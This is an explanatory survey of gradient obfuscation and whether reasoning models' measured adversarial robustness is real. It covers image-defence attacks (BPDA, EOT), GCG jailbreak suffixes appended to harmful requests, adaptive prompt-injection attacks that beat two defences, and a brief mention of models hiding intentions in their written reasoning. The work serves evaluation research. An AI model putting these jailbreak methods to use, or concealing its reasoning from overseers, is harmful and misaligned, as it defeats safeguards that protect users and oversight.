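# Gradient obfuscation and the measured adversarial robustness of reasoning models

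## What gradient obfuscation is and why reasoning models raise the question

A machine-learning system has gradient obfuscation when attackers can't get useful gradients from it, even though inputs that break it still exist. A gradient describes how much a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower a chosen score. Many automated attacks on neural networks follow gradients, so a system that makes gradients useless to attackers can do well in a security test without being any harder to break. Researchers first encountered this problem in image classifiers. Since 2025 the same concern has applied to reasoning models, which are language models that generate a long passage of working text before they answer.

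*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that many attacks on OpenAI's o1 models succeeded in a smaller share of samples when the models reasoned for longer, often close to none, even though the models had not been trained against those attacks. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when an attacker chooses part of its input to make it fail. Making models bigger had done little to improve it, so a gain from longer reasoning alone would matter a good deal. But an attack's success rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. The rate can also fall because long, randomly sampled reasoning weakens the attack, even if the model is no more robust.

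A failed attack is weaker evidence about a defence than a successful one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working bypass is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Let R be the share of test inputs for which no change available to the attacker breaks the system, and let R(A) be the share that survives a particular attack A. Since A tries only some of the possible changes, R can never exceed R(A), so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, treat robustness measured with an attack as an upper bound. If R(A) rises from 60% to 90% as the thinking budget (the number of reasoning tokens a model may or must generate before answering) grows, R may have risen too, or it may have stayed at 10% throughout.

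### Adversarial inputs and the search for them

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen or altered to make a model fail. The classic examples are images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph by shifting its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. They explain that small changes add up across many inputs. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the unfavourable direction moves the sum by εmn. Since n runs to many thousands, the sum can change a lot even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

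The gradient supplies the unfavourable direction, and that turns an attack into an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a search, within a set of permitted changes, for the change that makes the model's loss as large as possible, where the loss is a number that grows as the model gets the right label more wrong. Their standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

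xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the current image, y its true label, L the loss and α the step size. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel, takes a small step that raises the loss, and then replaces the result with the nearest image that the permitted changes allow (Proj). To test whether this search was reliable, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

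That finding need not hold for networks built differently from the ones they tested. Mądry and colleagues describe the defender's aim as a model with no adversarial examples, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily". A defence can make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a defence that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so that tiny changes to an image make the output jump and the gradient is of little use. They estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the input and ran PGD on that for 100 steps. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network would have been more robust without the defence.

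Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The usual white-box method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attacker appends a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to a request the model would normally refuse, and tries to raise the probability that the reply opens with a fixed phrase of agreement. At each step, the gradient gives a rough estimate of which substitutions would help most at each position in the string. GCG draws a random batch from that shortlist, runs the model on each candidate to get its exact loss, and keeps the best. On the open model Vicuna, this produced the exact target phrase for 88 of 100 requests, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt, the best earlier method they tried. The loss on the opening phrase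 is a surrogate loss, a stand-in for the harmful reply the attacker wants, so counting the phrase as success can mislead. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scoring replies by their opening words consistently overestimates attack success compared with judging what the replies mean.

It is unclear how much the gradient helps an attack, even on ordinary language models. Chen and colleagues built a GCG variant that drops the gradient shortlist and just tries substitutions. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an input filter, it succeeded on 88.0% of prompts within 100 steps. Putting the gradients back cut that to 42.7%. This second figure averages three runs at 42%, 82% and 4%, so the exact size of the drop means little, but the result offers little evidence that gradients help with text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker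 Moves Second*, call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommend other methods. So when a gradient attack fails on a reasoning model, the reasoning may not be the cause.

### What the attacker knows, and whether the attack adapts

A white-box attacker can use the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only what the model returns to queries, and Nasr and colleagues further distinguish attackers who see output probabilities from those who see only the generated text. In the white-box setting Athalye and colleagues use, the attacker knows everything about the system except its random draws at test time, for which the attacker knows only the distribution. An attack on a system that samples therefore has to work across draws the attacker can't predict.

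Attacks can also be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack is a set of inputs prepared in advance, often against older models, while an adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Nasr and colleagues compare the two on two defences against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. One defence marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search that used no gradients succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Adaptive attacks can still miss a defence's weaknesses. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented had already held up in an evaluation with adaptive attacks.

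### How a reasoning model produces an answer

Developers train a reasoning model to write out a reasoning chain before its answer. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, the forerunner of its open model R1. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for correct answers and, separately, for enclosing its reasoning between a pair of markers.

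Chain and answer both come out one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one, which then becomes part of the input for the next step. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the pick is. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the procedure always takes the likeliest token and the same prompt should give the same text. Reasoning models often do not run that way. According to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek's documentation recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for R1, to prevent endless repetition. So the same prompt leads to a different chain each time, and the probability of an answer a to a prompt x is a sum over every chain r the model might have written:

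P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

With chains of thousands of tokens the number of terms is astronomical, and an attacker gets to see a handful of them.

Reasoning models generate a chain of thought before answering, which complicates gradient-based attacks. Picking a token is a discrete step, so the ordinary gradient cannot pass through it. A common workaround is to sample a chain beforehand, hold it fixed, and score how probable the attacker's target answer is after it. But this fixed-chain loss does not account for how a new suffix changes which chains the model tends to write. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly criticizes GCG's fixed opening phrase as a biased and non-adaptive estimate of the attacker's true goal, because it ignores what the model currently generates. A fixed target leaves out much more in a reasoning model, where thousands of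 generated tokens lie between the attacker's text and the answer.

Sampling can also help attackers. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) attacked four open non-reasoning models and sampled many replies to each attack prompt, instead of judging one greedy reply as is usual. This raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computation. When a model's replies are sampled, an attack prompt may work only some of the time. If it works on three replies in a hundred, an optimiser that checks one reply will usually miss it, but an attacker who can send the prompt repeatedly can still succeed.

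### Three explanations for a measured gain

When attack success falls as reasoning gets longer, the drop can have three causes, and they can mix.

**Real robustness.** The inputs that break the model have become rarer, or have vanished, or work on a smaller share of draws.

Gradient obfuscation means that inputs that break the model still exist, but the gradients do not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues traced this in image defences to steps without a usable derivative, randomness and very deep computation. A reasoning model's long sampled chain of thought plausibly involves all three. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, offer a recent parallel. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) reports that a version of GCG made no progress against them in 50 steps. The gradients were at least as large as in ordinary models, but their direction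 changed with the random mask the attack sampled, and the loss fluctuated when it should have climbed. The paper sensibly claims resistance only to short attacks of this class.

**Weak evaluation** means that the attack failed for reasons unrelated to gradients, such as stale prompts, a small budget or a bug. When Chen and colleagues let the tokens used during their search differ slightly from those the model received in the final test, success dropped from 88.0% to 9.3% of prompts. A search can also be too slow to run. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025), which tried to plant triggers in both the prompt and the output of reasoning models, estimated that some of its GCG searches would take 80 days and others more than 8,000. Nasr and colleagues allow that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, but not if a few days on rented hardware would overcome it.

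Gradient obfuscation affects only attacks that use the target model's gradients. Human testers and fixed lists of jailbreak prompts don't use them, so if these attacks fail more often when the model reasons for longer, the explanation is either real robustness or weak evaluation.

Randomness can also obstruct searches that don't use gradients. Chen and colleagues ran the gradient-free version of their attack on defences that randomly alter the input, and the models still refused 62% to 88% of the harmful requests, against 0% to 2% for defences without randomness. They do not believe the high figures, since a 20-token suffix is long enough to change what a request means. Random scores probably made it hard for the attack to tell good candidates from bad ones. They call this "obfuscated optimization", a broader term than gradient obfuscation, and sampled reasoning could cause it as well. Under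 the narrower definitions above, it counts as weak evaluation.

In AI safety, "obfuscation" also refers to models learning to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. This is a separate problem from gradient obfuscation, and a model could have either without the other.

### The two positions

Zaremba and colleagues hold that reasoning helps a model apply its rules more reliably. They compare the model to a judge applying the law, who makes fewer mistakes when given time. Two points support their view: the same extra computation improves the models on ordinary tasks, and most of their attacks used no gradients from the target, so obfuscation cannot explain those results. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) also found an advantage without using gradients. It tested nine frontier reasoning models under pressure over several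 turns of conversation, and most held up significantly better than ordinary instruction-tuned models, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from reasoning and how much from the rest of their training.

There is evidence against the view that reasoning acts as a judge, at least for refusals. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open reasoning models at the first token of the chain. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, and its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the chain. Turning reasoning on left the majority verdict unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model improved at both refusing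 harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These prompts were whole requests that a model either refuses or answers. Extra reasoning may well help more on tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as doing a sum while ignoring planted text, where OpenAI found its clearest gains.

The rival position is that reasoning mainly hinders the attacker's search. The history of image defences and the mechanics of sampled chains both support this view. So does an acknowledgement by Zaremba and colleagues, who optimised one of their attacks by gradient descent on chains sampled beforehand and were less confident that its more restricted form was as strong as it could be. The view's weak point is that measured robustness also rises under attacks that use no gradients, which its proponents can explain only by claiming that those attacks were poor too.

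The positions lead to different predictions. If longer reasoning helps a model apply its rules better, attack success should keep falling as the thinking budget grows, even as the attacks improve. If it mostly hinders the attacker's search, a better attack should succeed about as often at large thinking budgets as at small ones.

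## The 2018 image defences that blocked gradients

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined defences against adversarial images from papers newly accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They chose the nine defences that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradient obfuscation. The researchers' new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the limits on image changes that each defence's designers had set.

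The table compares the designers' results with the new ones for several of the defences. Accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under attack. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
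| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial images during training and teach the model to label them correctly. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is well short of the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding, but this limited robustness was real, because attacks made progress against the model and still failed on nearly half the images. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy to 30%. The designers had trained that model against a weak attack, and it had not learned to resist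 a stronger one.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues sort the defences by what goes wrong with the gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, where each one marks a threshold below the value. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero. When the value passes 0.70, the seventh digit jumps from 0 to 1.

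Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in how it processes the input. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of each layer's activations to zero, with odds that depend on their size, and scales up the rest, so each run gives a different gradient. The defence's designers had tested it only with attacks that took a single step along one such gradient.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next round. The gradient through the whole loop is a product of many factors. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.9 per round shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 increases it nearly 14,000-fold. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to make an image more like the training data before classifying it, has this problem. Its designers dismissed attacks on the full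 procedure, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required.

### Getting a usable gradient back

Attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around shattered gradients. Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network to get the loss, and the backward pass works back through the layers, multiplying their derivatives. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the derivative of the layer that shatters the gradient with the derivative of a smooth function that approximates that layer.

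The easiest case is a preprocessing step g that barely changes the image, such as JPEG compression. Since g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker compresses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed version, and applies the resulting step to the original image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) shows that this takes little code, because the backward function for the JPEG step just returns the gradient it receives.

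Thermometer encoding needs a different stand-in because it turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump with a ramp that starts at the threshold. For a pixel at 0.66, the ramps for the six thresholds below it all have a slope of 1, so the gradient passes through. The attack reduced accuracy to 0%, or to 1% when they halved the permitted change.

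Each BPDA step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. But the forward pass has to stay exact. Using the smooth approximation on both passes made the attack ineffective against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding, presumably because the attacker was optimising against a different model.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients. The attacker targets the average output over the defence's random draws, and estimates its gradient from a sample:

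∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x))

Here t is a random transformation, E is the average over its distribution, and t₁ to tₖ are fresh draws at every step of the attack.

Suppose a defence processes each image in one of four equally likely ways, and the gradients of the loss with respect to one pixel are +3, +2, +3 and −4. An attacker who is trying to raise the loss and happens to draw the fourth will darken the pixel. Darkening it by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.04 for that draw but lowers it by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03 for the other three, so the average loss falls by 0.01. An attacker who averages the four gradients gets +1 and brightens the pixel instead, which raises the average loss by 0.01.

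Random resizing and padding rescales a 299-by-299 image to a random size and pads it to 331 by 331 at a random position, which gives 12,528 combinations. Its designers tested attacks computed against a small fixed set of these combinations and called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". The resulting images fooled the combinations in the small set but not enough of the others. EOT needs only a reasonable sample of the combinations to estimate an average over all of them. Athalye and colleagues used it to make the classifier give a wrong label of their choosing for every test image, and they counted a success only if the image worked ten times out of ten. They also argue that a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial image takes ten seconds instead of one.

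The gradient of a randomised defence's average output equals the average of its gradients only if the input doesn't affect the defence's random choices. Stochastic activation pruning doesn't meet this condition, because the probability of dropping an activation depends on the image. An attack that averaged gradients over ten draws per step ignored this dependence and still reduced accuracy to 0%. In a reasoning model, the prompt affects every token of the chain of thought, so ignoring the dependence could matter much more.

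Reparameterisation lets an attacker bypass loops that make gradients vanish or explode. If the defence runs an optimisation loop g before the classifier f, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z instead of over images, using gradients of f(h(z)), which don't pass through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which protects a classifier of handwritten digits. The defence has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into an image of a digit. Given an input x, it searches for the z whose image is closest to x and classifies that image instead. The attacker minimises

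‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where the first term keeps the image close to the original, ℓ is low when the classifier gets the label wrong, and c sets the balance. This worked on every image, with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defence.

However, those images would fool only a perfect version of Defense-GAN. The real search is imprecise and shifts them slightly, which undoes the attack. BPDA fooled the actual defence on 45% of images, so the defence counts as only partly broken. Reparameterisation therefore did not break any of the nine defences as built. But it showed that the idea behind Defense-GAN was wrong, since the generator can produce adversarial images itself, and that some of the remaining protection came from the imprecise search.

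### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is obfuscating gradients:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack is stronger in the white-box setting, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more.
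3. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole image, so success should reach 100%.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none. Trying 100,000 random changes is a crude search that a working gradient attack should beat.
5. Raising the limit on changes does not raise the success rate. Everything the smaller limit allows, the larger one allows too.

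All five check an attack by comparing it with something it should beat or match. They do not estimate how robust the model is.

Some of the original papers already contained these signs. Adversarial images made on a different model cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack left it at 80%. The Defense-GAN paper reported an attack with no limit on distortion that fooled its most vulnerable model on at most 30% of images.

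Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but designers of later defences began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that their gradients were sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection (PNI) adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during training how strong the noise should be. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a standard image network on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. Under ten steps of PGD, the plain network kept 50.94% accuracy and the PNI network 60.60%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at every step, the PNI network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the plain network.

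Popovic and colleagues relied on the original PNI paper's clean result on the five signs and did not repeat all the checks on their own networks. Their averaged attack also used 25 times as many gradient computations, and they did not test the plain network against an attack that used as much computation. The evidence that noise does harm is therefore weaker than the evidence that most of the ten-point gain was not real.

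Noise can hide the second sign because it weakens black-box attacks too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends gradient-free attacks as a test for useless gradients, but notes that those available at the time did badly against randomised models. If gradient-based and gradient-free attacks both fail, comparing them doesn't show whether the gradients are useless. The paper's own checklist is much longer, and it calls the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. One check, useful for any randomised system, is to fix the randomness to a single value and confirm that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it.

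Attacks that use EOT can also miss weaknesses. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) examines defences whose loss is so uneven that an accurate gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Its attack averages gradients over slightly shifted copies of the image as well as over the defence's random draws. One target was weight-covariance alignment, a noise-based defence that its designers had tested with EOT. The defence kept 58.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, but only 37.6% when the attack included smoothing. Smoothing also cut the accuracy of two defences that use no randomness by about 18 points each.

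### Choosing a loss worth following

Averaging over random draws gives a more precise gradient, but this helps only if the loss is a good guide to the attack's success. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) ask for a consistent loss, meaning one where a higher value implies a stronger attack. It is easy to choose an inconsistent one. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to give any wrong label to a photograph of a cat, and uses the probability of "dog" as the loss to maximise. One altered image gets 0.40 for dog and 0.45 for cat. Another gets 0.25 for dog and 0.20 for cat, with the rest spread thinly over other labels. The first has the higher loss, but only the second fools the classifier.

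A related problem affected one of the nine ICLR papers, which proposed detecting adversarial images with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic based on the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours in the data. The paper did not present LID as a defence, but it tested an attack that tried to evade the detector by adding an LID term to the loss. The attack never succeeded. The term's gradient is computed from the distances to the image's current neighbours, so following it can move the image in the wrong direction for the neighbours the attacker would ideally have.

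Athalye and colleagues dropped the term, and this simpler loss worked where the more carefully tailored one had failed. They ignored the detector and looked for images that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as normal, close to its 98% rate for untouched images.

### Randomness mistaken for security

Some of the 2018 designers credited randomness itself for the strength of their defences. The team behind input transformations called the attacker's ignorance of the random draws "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". Carlini and colleagues accept fresh random draws as a legitimate secret, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. But keeping the draw secret helps only if an image that fools the classifier on one draw usually fails on the next. Against random resizing and padding, the same adversarial image worked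 ten times in a row.

Several of these defences were not random enough to need EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the attacks with one random draw per step and no averaging. Against random resizing and padding, they reached 100% success with 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the EOT attack. They used 500 computations instead of 5,000 against activation pruning, and 1,000 instead of 30,000 against input transformations, where the success rate was 99%.

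The four-draw example suggests why this works. Three of the four draws point the right way, so an attacker who takes many small steps, with a new draw each time, still drifts towards a higher loss. Gao and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier than forcing a particular one. But their result suggests that much of the apparent robustness came from weak evaluation. One team had taken a single gradient step, and another had reused a few fixed patterns.

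Adding more randomness makes classification harder, because the classifier has to recognise images that the defence has altered. Gao and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which two classes of numbers are spread around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The defence adds random noise, and the designer refits the classifier to the noisy data. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift a number by 0.5, their formulas show a small apparent gain in robustness. The share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack rises from 82.2% to 83.9%. But accuracy without an attack drops from 84.1% to 76.0%, so the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack falls from 69.1% to 63.8%. Taking a majority vote over many noisy copies restores the lost accuracy but removes the apparent gain.

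In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) instead removed the randomness from three later defences by fixing the random seed, so that each defence processed the same image the same way every time. Two kept nearly all their measured robustness in normal use. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with a single fixed noise pattern, but returned to its original level when it alternated between three. Most of the protection in all three defences came from steps that work without randomness, such as removing noise or combining predictions from several copies of an image.

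Some researchers continued to trust randomness after the 2018 defences had failed. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of 25 image transformations in random order. It withstood EOT attacks that averaged over 10 or 40 draws per step, and Mucsányi and colleagues still rank it in their textbook among the best defences available in 2023. A year earlier, Gao and colleagues had noted that another team broke BaRT three years after its release, using a more elaborate adaptive attack.

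## Image defences that spend more computation at test time

Some later image defences used extra computation during classification to gain robustness, much as a reasoning model uses extra tokens. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Each defence ran an iterative procedure on every image, so classification took 2 to 518 times as long as usual. All nine were less robust under the new attacks than their designers had reported. When the underlying classifier was already robust, the extra computation never improved its robustness.

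### Purification and adaptation

An ordinary (static) classifier applies the same weights to every image. Input purification alters the image before it reaches the classifier. Model adaptation changes the classifier's weights or internal activations to suit each image.

The purification defence by Shi and colleagues makes two altered copies of an image, a₁(x) and a₂(x), and measures how far the classifier's outputs for them differ:

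‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖

It adjusts the image in five gradient steps to shrink this difference, does this for each of eleven limits on the size of the adjustment, and keeps the best result. That takes 110 forward and backward passes before classification. An adaptation defence by Chen, Li and Zhang instead adds corrections to the activations at each layer. It relies on the assumption that the errors an adversarial image causes in the activations grow from layer to layer.

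The table names each of the nine defences after its first author and orders them from fastest to slowest. All accuracy figures are for CIFAR-10 images under attack. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or 2/255 for Chen's defence.

| Defence | Running time | Attack in the new test | Reported accuracy | New accuracy | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 2× | Transfer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
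| Qian | 4× | Direct gradient | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Alfarra | 8× | Labels only | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hwang | 40× | BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Wu | 46× | Transfer, BPDA, EOT | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Chen | 59× | BPDA | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Yoon | 176× | Direct gradient, EOT | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Mao | 407× | BPDA, EOT | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Shi | 518× | BPDA along the path | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

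The 34.5% for Chen's defence comes from Croce and colleagues, who could not fully reproduce the 50% its designers had claimed.

Four defences (Kang, Hwang, Wu and Mao) weakened a classifier that adversarial training had already made robust. Hwang's lowered its robustness by 5.5 percentage points, and the other three lowered it by two points or less. Wu's made almost no difference to two other classifiers. The evidence that these three defences don't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm. The defences by Qian, Chen and Shi added between 3.7 and 5.6 points to classifiers with little or no robustness of their own. Yoon's added 33.7 points, a substantial gain but less than half of what its designers had reported.

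### Why the original tests missed these attacks

The defence's iterative optimisation made gradients hard to compute. Chen, Li and Zhang argued that differentiating through it was too difficult, and tested the defence with images made to fool the unprotected classifier. Croce and colleagues let the defence compute its corrections, held them fixed, and took the gradient of the final classification only. With the same 20 attack steps, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD lowered it to 5.6%. The fixed-chain loss for reasoning models also holds the intermediate computation fixed, although a chain of thousands of tokens is much larger than a set of small corrections.

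BPDA usually treats purification as if it returned the image unchanged, which gets less accurate as the number of steps grows. To attack Shi's defence, Croce and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images along the purification path, so that the attack pushed each image towards a wrong label. The original 51.02% came from a one-step attack on the unprotected classifier. The defence's designers had often found that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, which is a standard warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

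Yoon and colleagues' defence adds random noise to an image, removes it in ten steps, and averages the classifier's output over ten such runs. This randomness makes the gradients noisy. Yoon and colleagues tested the defence with EOT, which averages gradients over random draws, but combined it with BPDA, which approximates gradients, although every step of the defence was differentiable. Croce and colleagues computed the actual gradient and averaged it over 200 draws at each of ten attack steps.

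Long running times limit every kind of attack, because each attack step has to run the defence again. To test Mao's defence on a single graphics card, Croce and colleagues had to process images in batches of 50 instead of 512. They acknowledge that this may have weakened the defence, which compares the images in a batch with one another.

### Transferring attacks from the unprotected classifier

A tester can avoid differentiating through a defence by making adversarial images for the classifier alone and then running them through the full system. This transfer attack takes little computation but is easy to get wrong. Kang's and Mao's teams had both used AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that by default returns the original image whenever an attack fails. Because the underlying classifiers were already robust, most of the "transferred" images had no adversarial changes. When Croce and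 colleagues instead transferred the highest-loss images, including those that had not fooled the classifier, the accuracy of Kang's defence fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

Alfarra's defence shows how much obfuscation alone can raise measured robustness. It takes two gradient steps that make the classifier more confident in whichever label it chose first. Apart from rare numerical errors, these steps can't change the label, so they can't make the classifier more robust. Its designers still measured 79.2% accuracy under attack, because near-certain outputs give little useful information to attacks based on gradients or confidence scores. Croce and colleagues used RayS, a search that sees only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. Transferred adversarial images lowered both figures to 63.7%.

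Transfer attacks can also make a defence seem more robust than it is. Hwang's defence kept 56.0% accuracy on transferred images, which looked like an improvement on the classifier's 49.3%, but attacking the full system with BPDA lowered its accuracy to 43.8%.

Croce and colleagues also fixed the random seed in some tests, so that the defence made the same random choices during the attack and the final evaluation. This tested whether its protection came from optimisation or from randomness. Mao's defence scored 58.4% with random draws and EOT, and 56.4% with a fixed seed and no averaging, so randomness contributed little. Later researchers got a very different result with diffusion models.

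### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification uses many steps and fresh randomness, which makes it the closest image defence to a sampled reasoning chain. A diffusion model generates images by starting with noise and removing it gradually. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into the DiffPure defence. It first mixes the incoming image x with random noise ε:

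x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The number α sets how much of the original image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, adding a little new noise each time, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Too little initial noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, and too much destroys the object in the picture.

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with EOT. The best adversarially trained model of the same architecture, without extra training data, reached 65.24%. They attacked the whole defence, using the adjoint method because ordinary backpropagation needs memory for every denoising step. The adjoint method computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process, which takes a constant amount of memory.

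This gradient turned out to be poor. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that the adjoint method is exact in theory but depends in practice on a numerical solver. They instead backpropagated through a process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used theirs. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack still left 63.60%. *ADBM* (2024) later attacked DiffPure with full gradients and measured a similar accuracy of 45.83%.

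Lee and Kim found an even larger gap for GDMP, a related defence that steers the purified image towards the input. Its accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works badly here because diffusion, unlike JPEG compression, changes even clean images considerably. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purified images were more than three times as far from the clean original as the attacked images were.

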